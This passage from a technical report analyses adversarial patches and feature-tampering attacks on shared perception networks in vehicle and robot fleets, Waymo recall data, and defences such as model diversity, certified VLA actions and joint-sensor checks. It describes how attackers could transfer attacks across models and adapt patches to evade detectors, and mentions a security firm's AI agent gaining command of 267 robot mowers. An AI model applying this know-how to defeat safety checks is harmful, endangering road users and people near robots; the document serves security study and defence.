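| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail because it is weak at just one distance. On the network used to compute the attack, RP₂ succeeded in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. False signs are a greater danger than hidden ones for cars with this kind of memory. SIB's transferred version had an estimated 64.2% chance of creating a false sign, compared with 12.4% for hiding a real one.

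These estimates treat the moments as independent, so they are too low for hiding attacks that tend to either work or fail for an entire approach.

Memory also can't explain the differences between the cars. No attack fooled C1, which has no such memory, but two attacks fooled C2, which does. C1's network may have been less similar to the surrogates. The scoring rule may also have contributed, because an attack could count as failed if the car displayed the stop sign even briefly before passing it.

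Some attacks that failed in the test might work at normal speeds. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, which gives a car far more time to detect a sign than it has in traffic. Suppose a car can see a sign from 30 metres away and needs one second to store it, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second. By the formula, the attack would succeed on about 24% of passes at 5 mph but on about 75% at 25 mph.

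### Field incidents

Researchers staged all of these attacks on production cars. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, lists the Tesla experiments as Incident 159 but has downgraded the entry to an issue because it doesn't meet the current criteria for an incident.

Staged tests can't show whether anyone has used an adversarial example against several vehicles in traffic. Such an attack could be hard to recognise afterwards, because a car that misses a stop sign with stickers on it may seem to have made an ordinary mistake. Investigators would need the camera images, and preferably the car's neural network, to tell the difference.

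### Vehicles that exchange features

Some proposed systems let vehicles share what they perceive, so that one car can warn another of a pedestrian hidden behind a truck. The vehicles can exchange raw sensor data, finished detections, or intermediate features from their backbones. Features use less bandwidth than raw data and preserve more detail than detections, but they are useful only if the receiver can interpret them.

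The simplest solution is for every vehicle to run the same network. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026), a study of defences for cars with lidar, assumes that all the vehicles have the same encoder, the same fusion module and the same detection head. The process then has four steps:

1. Each vehicle runs its sensor data through the encoder.
2. It broadcasts the resulting map of features to the vehicles nearby.
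3. Each receiver combines these maps with its own.
4. The receiver's detection head finds objects in the combined map.

An attacker who controls one of the vehicles can change its feature map before broadcasting it. Write Fᵢ for the map from vehicle i, and suppose that the attacker controls vehicle 1 and adds a change δ. The receiver's output is then

head(fuse(F₁ + δ, F₂, …, Fₙ))

The attacker chooses δ to make the receiver miss real objects or detect false ones. This attacker can change the features directly, by any amount that doesn't make the message look suspicious, whereas a patch can alter them only through the pixels a camera records.

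Gupta and colleagues' work on transfer suggested that direct changes to one model's internal features usually fail on another because each model has its own internal coordinates. Cooperative vehicles lack this protection by design, because they need common coordinates to use each other's features. Using different backbones does not necessarily restore it. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) includes among its targets systems in which vehicles with different backbones or sensors cooperate through a shared feature space.

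The fusion step determines how much of the change survives. If the receiver averages the maps of five vehicles, a change of 10 in one of them moves the average by only 2. If it takes the largest value at each position, a single inflated value can pass through in full. The survey *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023) cites experiments by Tu and others in which altered messages made perception worse, but less so when more honest vehicles took part.

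*CP-Guard+* (2025) states that attacks on the features that vehicles exchange typically require white-box access, and that honest vehicles' feature maps weaken simpler black-box attacks. If every vehicle has the same network, one participating car may be enough to give an attacker white-box access.

An altered broadcast reaches every vehicle in range but may not affect them all equally. Each vehicle combines it with different features, captured from a different position, so a change designed to hide a pedestrian from one car may be too weak to hide the same pedestrian from another car that has a clear view.

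## What sharing a model does to the risk of a fleet

An experiment on one network or one car measures the chance that it fails. A fleet operator must also consider how many machines could fail together. When several units fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. An adversarial patch that fools a shared network can produce one, and so can a software bug or a bad batch of brake pads.

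A backup is less useful when the same cause can disable both it and the robot it replaces. Suppose a warehouse has a spare for each robot, and every robot has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If failures are independent, a robot and its spare both fail on 0.01% of days. Now suppose a tenth of each robot's failures come from a cause that affects both. They then fail together on about 0.11% of days (0.1 × 1% from the shared cause, plus 0.9% × 0.9% from coincidence), which is about eleven times as often, even though each robot still fails on 1% of days.

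### The same average with a different spread

The table compares two fleets of 1,000 machines facing an attack that nobody has tested on them and that has a 10% chance of defeating any given model. In one fleet every machine runs the same model, while in the other every machine runs a different model and the models fail independently.

| | One shared model | 1,000 independent models |
|---|---|---|
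| Expected number of vulnerable machines | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that no machine is vulnerable | 90% | Practically zero |
| Chance that between 80 and 120 are vulnerable | 0% | About 97% |
| Chance that at least 500 are vulnerable | 10% | Practically zero |

With a shared model, either every machine in the fleet is vulnerable or none is. In the independent fleet, the number of vulnerable machines averages 100, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. The chance of at least 500 being vulnerable, which is 42 standard deviations above the average, is below one in 10²⁰⁰.

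Sharing a model doesn't change the expected harm if each failed machine adds the same amount of harm. It matters when harm grows faster than the number of failures. A city can probably work around 100 stalled taxis, but 1,000 could block the routes that ambulances and tow trucks need. Sharing lowers the risk from an attacker who only wants to make one machine fail, no matter which. The attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding against the uniform fleet, while the independent fleet almost certainly contains a vulnerable machine.

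### An attacker who tests first

The averages are equal only if nobody has tested the attack first. Someone who owns one machine from the fleet can try attacks on it until one works. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, this takes ten attempts on average, and the chance of finding at least one working attack in 20 attempts is 88%.

In the uniform fleet, an attack that works on the test machine works on all 1,000 machines, barring differences in what their cameras record. In the independent fleet, it works on the test machine and an expected 10% of the other 999, or about 101 machines in total. A successful test therefore raises the expected number of vulnerable machines tenfold in the uniform fleet but barely changes it in the independent fleet.

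An attacker relying on trial and error also needs more attempts when the models differ. An untested attack has a one in 100 chance of defeating two particular independent models and a one in 1,000 chance of defeating three. Real attackers can have better odds, because real models are not fully independent and an attacker with the weights of several models can optimise one patch against all of them.

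### Mixed fleets

Most actual arrangements fall between these extremes. Suppose a fleet consists of k groups of equal size and each group runs its own model. The attacker has an attack that works on one group's model, and it transfers to each of the other models with probability t. The expected share of the fleet that is vulnerable is then

1/k + (1 − 1/k)t

The first term is the group whose model the attacker used, and the second is the rest of the fleet multiplied by the transfer rate.

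| Number of groups | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 70% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 64% |

The expected share never falls below the transfer rate, t, however many groups there are. At a transfer rate of 0.6, going from four models to ten lowers the expected share by only six percentage points. Keeping four models and cutting the transfer rate to 0.2 lowers it by 30 points. Paying for more models therefore reduces the risk only a little if the same attacks work on most of them.

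The formula relies on several simplifications:

- All groups are the same size. If one model runs on 70% of the fleet, an attacker will probably choose that model, and at t = 0.2 the expected share is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 76%.
- The attacker has only one of the models. With two of the four, and one attack that works on both, the expected share at t = 0.2 rises from 40% to 60%, even if the attack transfers no better to the other two.
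- Every pair of models has the same transfer rate. Measured rates differ between pairs and even between the two directions of one pair, so a well-informed attacker can pick the surrogate that reaches the most machines.

The result is also only an average. With four groups and t = 0.2, if the attack transfers to each of the other three models independently, it defeats all four 0.8% of the time. If instead one attack in five works on every model and the rest work only on the first, all four fail 20% of the time. The expected share is 40% in both cases, and the average transfer rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

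### Why published transfer rates don't fit the formula

Published experimental rates vary too widely to settle the value of t. Mamede and colleagues measured 7.21% for AutoAttack between deepfake detectors, which would put the expected share in a four-model fleet at 30%. Wang and colleagues measured 70.9% for a recent attack on a Swin transformer, which would put it at 78%.

Here, t is the probability that an attack known to work on one model also works on another. Some studies' success rates overstate t because they include images that the target model misclassified even before the attack.

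Most studies also compute a new perturbation for every image and average the success rates over thousands of images. A fleet encounters the same physical object repeatedly, and that object's success rate could be far from the average. An error in one frame also doesn't necessarily change what the vehicle does. Transfer rates between academic models poorly predicted which attacks fooled production cars.

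To estimate t for its own fleet, an operator would have to take attacks that succeed on one of its models and test them on the others, with the real cameras and tracking software. The estimate would only cover the attacks it tried. Until it has run these tests, calculating the expected share for a range of transfer rates is safer than trusting a single figure.

### From vulnerable machines to harmed ones

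A machine can be vulnerable to a patch for years without ever passing it. The expected number of harmful events at one site is roughly

r × T × a × h

Here r is the number of fleet vehicles that pass the patch per hour, T is the number of hours before somebody removes the patch or the operator diverts the fleet, a is the chance that the patch fools a passing vehicle, and h is the chance that the resulting error causes harm. If 30 vehicles pass each hour, the patch fools 80% of them and 5% of the errors cause harm, there are 1.2 harmful events per hour. That is about 29 in a day, but only two or three if the operator diverts the fleet within two hours.

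Sharing a model mainly affects a, the share of the fleet on which an attack works. If transfer on the road follows the same formula, splitting the fleet into four equal groups that run different models, with a transfer rate of 0.2, lowers the average of a from 80% to 32%. The expected number of harmful events then falls by the same proportion. A quick response can reduce the harm at least as much as running different models.

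Placing the same pattern at more sites exposes more of the fleet. If each vehicle has an independent 3% chance of passing any given site during a day, one patch reaches 3% of the fleet and 20 patches reach about 46%. In a uniform fleet, the attacker can print the same design every time. However, each extra copy gives people another chance to notice the attack, and a cluster of identical failures is easier to recognise than a single one.

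A network intrusion has no such geographical limit. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), an article by a security firm, describes a test of a robotic lawnmower that had the same login details in every unit. Starting from one compromised mower, the testers' AI agent reached the manufacturer's message server, found 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could command any of them without having to bring anything into the other mowers' view.

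An intruder on a fleet's network can choose when to act and send every machine the same command at once. A computer worm can also spread by itself, because each infected computer attacks others. A car fooled by an adversarial patch doesn't normally fool the car behind it, although vehicles that exchange features are a possible exception. Weak network security is therefore probably a more direct route than a patch to the simultaneous failure of a whole fleet. However, a patch needs no network connection, so better passwords and encryption don't stop it.

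### What one machine can give away

Every machine that runs the shared perception network on board has to store the weights, so whoever owns one machine has physical access to a copy of the whole fleet's network. Manufacturers can encrypt the weights, but the machine must be able to decrypt them to run the network.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree encrypted their configuration files with a fixed key, which was the same in every unit the researchers checked. Anyone who extracted the key from one robot could use it on the others. The finding doesn't show that anyone obtained the weights of a perception network. But the same reasoning applies to shared weights, because an attacker needs to read them from only one robot, however well the others are protected. Researchers at Tencent Keen Security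 Lab were able to query a Tesla's own networks, which shows that such access is possible in practice.

Anybody can buy a consumer robot or a private car and take it apart to get at its model, but a robotaxi company may own its entire fleet. An attacker would then have to steal a vehicle, break into the company's systems, or build the attack on another model and rely on it to transfer. If the perception network has a public backbone, the attacker can download the backbone and skip most of this.

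### Software faults in a real fleet

No public record shows an adversarial patch harming a fleet, but ordinary software faults have affected every car in a fleet. In the United States, companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. The table draws on three that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed: NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

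| Fault | Vehicles affected | Events listed in the report | Update reached the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions | 26 December 2024 |
| Driving on while a school bus still showed its stop signals | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | 17 November 2025 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | 29 June 2026 |

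In each report, Waymo estimated that 100% of the affected vehicles had the defect. There were very few events relative to the number of vehicles, because the fault only mattered in situations that triggered it. The 16 collisions with barriers were spread over two years. An adversarial patch creates the triggering situation, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for a rare one to arise by chance.

Events can still cluster when many vehicles meet similar conditions. Five of the construction-zone entries happened in Phoenix on 19 April 2026, and another seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The Bay Area cars drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributed this to failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It is unclear from the report whether all seven cars entered at the same place, but this is the closest of the three cases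 to what a patch might do.

The school-bus fault shows how an update can spread a problem as well as repair one. Waymo's cars already had features to avoid blocking buses, and these caused no such trouble until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known event occurred on 22 September. It finished distributing a correction 56 days later.

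An operator can also restrict a whole fleet before it has a fix. Waymo limited freeway driving the day after the Bay Area events. It tightened its bad-weather restrictions on 20 April 2026, the same day an empty car entered a flooded road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles with two generations of the driving system, so newer equipment had not removed the fault.

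Central control is an advantage of a shared model. One team can study one failure and send the correction to every vehicle, while a fleet with four models may need four investigations and four sets of tests. But a correction that reaches every vehicle may still not fix the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's school-bus update had worked, because most of the reported violations had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

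The construction-zone problem also returned in some form. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) lists 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, after the June update. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway service nationwide. Waymo was still working on a repair when it announced a new recall on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

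These cases show that one fault can be present in every car and that a correction can take weeks even when the company controls the whole fleet. They are not evidence about how well attacks transfer, since nobody designed the inputs and some of the faults lay in prediction or planning. An adversarial weakness may be harder to remove than these faults, because an attacker who obtains the updated network can compute a new adversarial patch.

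### The monoculture debate

In 2003, long before these recalls, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft Windows exposed most of the world's computers to the same worms. They compared this with monoculture in farming, where a single disease can destroy an entire crop. They argued that extra computers protect against random faults, but not against an attack that can reach every copy of the same flaw. Their remedy was to use several kinds of system.

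Another remedy is to vary the copies of a single product, which doesn't require several suppliers. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) recounts Microsoft's announcement that year that Windows Vista would scramble its code to make attacks harder. Copies of one product can differ in ways that matter to an attacker and still behave alike for their users. Whether this can work for neural networks depends on how far attacks transfer between the varied copies.

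*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) extended the argument from security to automated decisions. It showed that firms competing for job applicants can make worse decisions overall if they all rely on one algorithm, even when that algorithm is the most accurate choice for each firm alone. This can happen without an attack or sudden failure.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the question to systems that share only some components. It proposed a measure, also useful for fleets, that divides the rate at which all systems fail on the same case by the rate expected if they failed independently. For example, two networks that each fail on 10% of inputs would both fail on 1% by chance. If they both fail on 3%, the ratio is 3. If the networks are identical, they both fail on the same 10%, and the ratio is 10.

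In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than chance would predict. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended on how the developer adapted the model. For both images and text, training only a simple head on fixed features consistently produced more shared failures than fine-tuning the model. These failures occurred without an attacker, but the pattern matches the attack experiments, in which products with a frozen backbone were also more exposed to the same attack.

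Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are less worried, although Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. This is their reply to critics who fear that a single hiring algorithm would shut some people out of every job. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that in its model of a hiring market, monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

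This defence doesn't carry over to vehicles, because the number of failures isn't fixed. When a firm rejects a candidate, somebody else can take the place, but a car that misses a pedestrian doesn't cause another car to detect one. Hedden and Raghavan's other argument for monoculture applies much better. They point out that a problem may be easier to detect and remove when all outcomes come from a single system.

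A maker also has a limited budget for testing. Suppose it could either maintain four independent models, each with a 10% chance of being vulnerable to an untested attack, or spend the same money on one model and reduce that chance to 2%. In a fleet of 1,000 machines, the expected number vulnerable would be 100 with four models and 20 with one. The chance that all 1,000 are vulnerable would be 0.01% with four models and 2% with one. The better choice depends on how much worse a total failure is than a partial one, and on whether the attacker can test attacks before using them. An attacker who can compute a working attack on the single model can use it against all 1,000 machines, despite the extra testing.

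### Cybersecurity and update rules

Two United Nations regulations address much of this risk for road vehicles in the countries that apply them, including Japan and the members of the European Union. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to have a certified cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the period after production. Before a vehicle type is approved, the manufacturer must assess its risks, including those from suppliers, and test the protections. The manufacturer must also monitor vehicles in use for attacks and respond to new threats within a reasonable time.

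UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to know which software their vehicles run, identify the vehicles that an update is meant for and protect the update against tampering. They must also check whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

These duties matter for shared models because they require a manufacturer to track its versions and plan for an attack on vehicles already on the road. But neither regulation prescribes a test against adversarial patches, limits how many vehicles may run the same network, or covers warehouse robots. The United States doesn't use this approval system. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can require a recall when a safety defect is discovered.

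## Ways to reduce fleet-wide failure

Rules that require a manufacturer to plan for attacks don't specify which defences it should build. It can vary the networks across its machines so that one attack works on fewer of them. It can keep a single network and make it harder to fool, or check the camera against information that a printed pattern can't alter. How well these defences work depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about them.

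### Fresh models on each device

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, proposed that each device should make its own networks after it leaves the factory. The method works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the weights of the factory network.
2. Retrain the result on the device until its accuracy on separate validation images stops improving.
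3. Repeat with new noise, for example until there are 20 networks.
4. Give each camera image to all the networks and use the most common answer. If they disagree, report a possible attack.

Someone who extracts the factory network does not have these 20 retrained networks, and each device has a different set. The tests used attacks computed on the factory network, with small images of digits, everyday objects and German traffic signs. A single newly trained network mislabelled 7% to 17% of the altered images. With 20 retrained networks and enough noise, the majority answer was correct for 98% of the altered objects and signs. Accuracy on unaltered signs stayed at about 97%.

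Making 20 sign classifiers took about 45 minutes on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles. At run time, the device can query the classifiers one at a time and stop once enough of them agree. The strictest setting used 8.4 classifiers on average and took about half as long as running all 20 in parallel.

However, these networks had only four convolutional layers. A robot policy with seven billion weights takes up 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so 20 copies would need 280 GB. Retraining the copies on the robot would be far harder than storing them.

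The 98% figure also comes from tests of a weak attack. Song and colleagues mostly used changes just large enough to fool the factory network, and attacks that barely cross a decision boundary transfer poorly even to a quantised copy of the same network. Larger changes fooled the new networks more often. An attacker who has the factory network and its training images could also repeat the noise and retraining, then compute one perturbation that works on many of the resulting networks. Song and colleagues tested only attacks designed for the factory network, so their results don't show how well the defence would work against this method.

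### Different copies for different users

Retraining isn't the only way to make copies differ. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the seller adds a small extra function to the network's output:

copyᵢ(x) = normalise(M(x) + Rᵢ(x))

Here M is the original network, which is the same in every copy, and Rᵢ is an "attractor" generated from a secret key for buyer i. The attractor rarely changes the copy's top answer on an ordinary image, but its value changes steeply as the image changes. An attacker's search therefore tends to follow the attractor to an altered image that only buyer i's copy misclassifies.

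The table shows how many of the adversarial examples that fooled one copy also fooled another. HSJ and GeoDA are attacks that use only the labels a network outputs.

| Difference between the copies | Objects, HSJ | Objects, GeoDA | Traffic signs, HSJ | Traffic signs, GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed used in training | 5.8% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Attractor | 2.5% | 9.2% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
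| Both | 2.5% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

Attractors mostly did better than separate training and needed far less time and storage. A separately trained copy took 3,800 seconds to train and 78 MB to store, while an attractor needed no training, took up 2 KB and ran in 0.4 milliseconds per image. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 94.5% on objects and from 95.8% to 95.3% on signs.

The formula also shows that anyone who can read a copy's weights can defeat the defence by dropping Rᵢ and attacking M. An image that fools M by a wide margin should fool most copies. Zhang and colleagues assume that buyers can't read the weights and suggest protected hardware to keep them secret, but a fleet operator can't rely on that secrecy if attackers can take a machine apart. Awad and colleagues also warn that earlier defences that obscured gradients gave a false sense of security, because attackers who adapted to them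 got around them easily.

Several buyers can instead pool their copies and average the outputs. Averaging n copies leaves M at full strength but partly cancels independent attractors, reducing their effect to about 1/√n of the original, or a fifth with 25 copies. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) found in *Adaptive Attractors* that the success rate of one such attack rose linearly with the number of copies.

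Zhang, Fang and Chang's remedy is to vary the attractor's strength, making it strong when the original network's top two classes are nearly tied or very far apart, and weak in between. With this change, the pooled attack's success rate levelled off at about 15% on images of objects, even with 40 copies. Another pooled attack was still gaining slowly at ten copies, and the researchers could not tell whether it would level off.

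### Seeds, heads and deliberate differences

Changing only the random seed gives less protection than the table suggests. Both attacks make only small changes to the image, so they are a mild test of whether attacks transfer between networks. Zhang and colleagues also found that networks trained with different seeds still had fairly similar gradients. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that patches transferred well to most of their retrained person detectors.

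Using different heads on one frozen backbone probably adds even less protection, because an attack on the backbone's features affects them all. Mamede and colleagues' comparisons suggest that changing the architecture, pretraining and training data together would help more.

Developers can also train networks to fail on different inputs. *DVERGE* (2020) trains the members of an ensemble to have different vulnerabilities, while *TRS* (2021) discourages aligned gradients and makes each member's loss smoother. Zhang and colleagues describe two related methods that researchers had tested on only two and six networks. These methods compare every pair of networks during training, so the computation required grows quickly. Six networks form 15 pairs, and 100 form 4,950.

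If such training made the gradients of m networks exactly perpendicular, a small step along one network's gradient would have no first-order effect on the others' loss, because δ·g = ε‖g‖ cos θ and cos θ would be zero. But an attacker with access to all m networks could step along the average of their gradients. If the gradients are equally long, the cosine between this step and each gradient is 1/√m. With two networks, the step would therefore raise each one's loss by 71% as much as a white-box step of the same size along that network's own gradient. With six, it would be 41%.

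Model diversity works best against an attacker who has only one of the models, because it lowers the transfer rate t in the mixed-fleet formula. An attack computed on all the models at once doesn't depend on t.

### Hardening the encoder

If many products use the same encoder, one improvement can protect them all. The usual method is adversarial training, which chooses the network's weights to solve this problem:

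minimise the average, over training images, of max L(f(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all δ within the budget

Searching for a damaging δ adds a lot of computation to training. A ten-step attack requires about eleven gradient computations per batch instead of one. Awad and colleagues used a version that needs less computation, called free adversarial training, which gets the image and weight gradients from the same computation and reuses each batch several times.

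Developers can train an encoder to resist attacks without using labels. *Robust CLIP* (2024) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder so that an altered image produces nearly the same features as the original encoder gave for the unaltered image. The training minimises the largest value of ‖b(x + δ) − b₀(x)‖² over all changes δ within the budget, averaged over images x, where b₀ is the original encoder and b is the new one. Because the features of ordinary images also stay close to their old values, developers can put the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest.

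Making a network robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, as it did for Awad and colleagues' classifiers, and can also make it a better surrogate for attacking other networks. The protection is limited to the kind of change used in training, so a network trained on changes of 2/255 per pixel value is not protected against a sticker that replaces part of the image with any colours the attacker chooses.

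For robot policies, Wang, Xu and Li describe SARF, a method that fine-tunes the visual encoder on attacked images to correct its disrupted attention. They caution that it may not adapt well to new attacks or to models with a different attention mechanism.

### Certified robot actions

A certified defence provides a proof against every attack within stated limits, including attacks not yet invented. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents one for VLAs. The defence masks parts of the camera image and checks whether the robot's planned movement stays roughly the same.

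The masks overlap so that any patch up to a chosen size lies entirely under at least one of them. If the patch is P pixels wide, each mask is M pixels wide and neighbouring masks are s pixels apart, this requires P ≤ M − s + 1. The defence doesn't know where the patch is, so it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with one mask, i, and let the policy predict a movement, Aᵢ.
2. Keep that mask in place, add a second mask, j, and predict the movement again. Do this for every possible second mask.
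3. If Aᵢ is close to all of these predictions, execute it and certify it.
4. Otherwise, start again with a different first mask. If none passes, execute the best candidate without a certificate.

At least one of the second masks must hide the whole patch, so the prediction made with that mask can't depend on the attack. A movement close to all the predictions is therefore close to a prediction that the attack didn't affect, whatever the patch looks like.

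Robot movements vary too much for an exact match, so the researchers measured how far each pair of masks normally shifts a movement when there is no attack. They then used further attack-free trials to set one overall tolerance as a multiple of these normal shifts. Their setting guarantees only that at least half of new attack-free trials will pass every check, so as many as half could go uncertified. A looser tolerance would certify more trials but prove less about each movement.

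The table shows average results under patch attacks on the four LIBERO suites. A trial counts as certified only if the robot completed the task and every movement passed.

| Policy | Completed the task | Completed and certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, with extra training on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.75% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% |

The first row doesn't isolate the effect of the defence. OpenVLA completed 94% of its tasks under attack here, but only about 68% to 77% without an attack in other groups' tests. The extra training on masked images probably made the policy better at the tasks themselves.

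The certified rates could be lower under future attacks. An attacker can't get a movement certified if that movement is far from all the attack-free predictions, but a patch that makes the predictions disagree can prevent certification. The robot then has to stop or continue without a guarantee. Even a certified movement can be wrong, because it only has to resemble what the policy would do with parts of its view hidden. Proving that the robot will complete its task also requires assuming that such movements are good enough.

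The proof also doesn't cover two separate patches or one larger patch, so an attacker could use either. In some of their tests, Lu, Peng and colleagues certified patches up to 38 pixels wide, which is about 3% of the area of a 224-by-224-pixel image. The patches in most of the robot experiments covered about 5%. Certifying larger patches lowered both success rates. A printed patch also looks bigger as a camera approaches it, so the guarantee could stop applying mid-task.

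With a grid of 8 by 8 masks, the algorithm must run the policy at least 66 times to certify a movement: once on the uncovered image, once with the first mask and 64 times with a second mask. Checking every combination would take 4,161 runs. The algorithm usually stops much earlier because it abandons a first mask as soon as one comparison fails, but even 66 runs are a lot of computation for a policy with billions of weights.

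A real robot arm running π0.5 completed nine of ten trials without a patch, four of ten with a patch, and six of ten with both a patch and the defence. Only three of those six successes had a full certificate. An improvement of two trials in ten could easily be due to chance.

### Comparing the camera with the joint sensors

A patch can make a robot policy misjudge where its own arm is, but it can't change the readings from the arm's joint sensors. Wang, Xu and Li propose a defence that relies on these readings. It uses the joint angles, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration to work out which squares of the image should contain the wrist and gripper. The software then compares the encoder's features for every square with typical features of the robot and of the background. Squares that look more like the robot get a larger weight, and the weights add up to 1.

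The software summarises the mismatch in one number:

D = √(Σ wₖdₖ²)

Here wₖ is the weight of square k and dₖ is its distance from the nearest square where the robot should be. If all the weight lies on the real arm, D is zero. If a patch moves 10% of the weight to a spot ten squares away, D is √(0.1 × 10²), or about 3.2.

When D is too high, the software finds the squares that contribute most to it, excluding those where the arm should be. It then blocks the encoder's attention to these squares one at a time until D falls below the threshold or the software reaches a limit on how much it may block. This requires neither retraining the policy nor examples of attacks.

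The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that an attacked frame gets a higher score than an unattacked one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Their method's average AUROC ranged from 0.974 to 0.999 across attacks on OpenVLA, and from 0.950 to 0.998 across attacks on π0. At a fixed threshold, it detected 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and falsely flagged 1.7% of clean ones. On π0, it detected 93.8% of attacked frames and falsely flagged 0.9% of clean ones.

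Deep kNN, a simpler detector that looks for unusual features and ignores the joint sensors, did slightly better on all three patches for π0. But it was much worse at detecting an extra robot arm inserted into the picture, with an AUROC of 0.71 on π0 and 0.78 on OpenVLA. The joint sensors are most useful in this case because the arm looks ordinary and only its position is wrong.

The defence also restored most of the lost performance. The table gives task success rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

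| Policy | Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 68% | 68% |
| OpenVLA | VLA-Hijack | 2% | 62% |
| OpenVLA | Extra robot arm | 4% | 60% |
| π0 | None | 92% | 92% |
| π0 | VLA-Hijack | 21% | 89% |
| π0 | Extra robot arm | 45% | 83% |

In the trial on a real arm, the defence raised the number of successes under attack from 5 to 16 out of 20, compared with 19 without an adversarial patch. The software detected the attack in all 20 trials. The improvement is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but with only 20 trials of one task and one type of patch, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

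Wang, Xu and Li also tested an attacker who knows the defence and adds D to the optimisation, so that the patch must cause wrong movements while keeping the mismatch low. With a small weight on D, the patch still worked but the software detected it. A large weight made the patch harder to detect, but it then did little more harm than random noise. In their other adaptive attack, preserving the arm's features weakened the patch in the same way.

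This is encouraging, but both adaptive attacks were versions of UADA and were tested only on OpenVLA's Spatial suite. An adaptive version of VLA-Hijack, which transfers better between policies, might find a better compromise.

A more basic limit is that the joint sensors can confirm only where the robot is. The check would miss an attack that makes the policy mistake a bowl for a plate but leaves the arm's features intact. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge this but expect such attacks to transfer less well because they may require detailed knowledge of the task. Pang and colleagues' patch gives some reason to doubt that, because it suppresses information about objects and still transferred to two robot policies. The defence was not tested against this patch, but might still catch it if the patch also disturbs the arm's features.

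The check also depends on accurate camera calibration. If a knock turns the camera by five degrees, the arm no longer appears at its predicted position, and the check distinguishes this from normal operation with an AUROC of about 0.95. This is useful for maintenance, but a loose camera can look like an attack.

### Radar, lidar and maps

A car can use its map and its non-camera sensors to confirm different parts of the scene. The position of its own body is of little use as a reference because its cameras mostly face outwards.

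| Source | Camera errors it can reveal | Camera errors it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | A hidden pedestrian, or an obstacle that isn't there | A wrong number on a speed limit sign |
| Radar | A hidden moving vehicle, or a wrong distance or speed | A false lane marking or a misread sign |
| Map | A missing permanent stop sign, or a lane that leads into oncoming traffic | A hidden pedestrian or a misread temporary sign |

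A second camera is a weaker check if it feeds the same network, because the same patch may fool both. The Tesla that followed a false lane had only cameras to check the lane against.

The effect of a cross-check also depends on what the car does when its sources disagree. Suppose a patch hides a pedestrian from the camera 80% of the time and the lidar independently misses 2% of pedestrians. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses the pedestrian 1.6% of the time. If it brakes only when both report one, it misses the pedestrian 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than with the camera alone.

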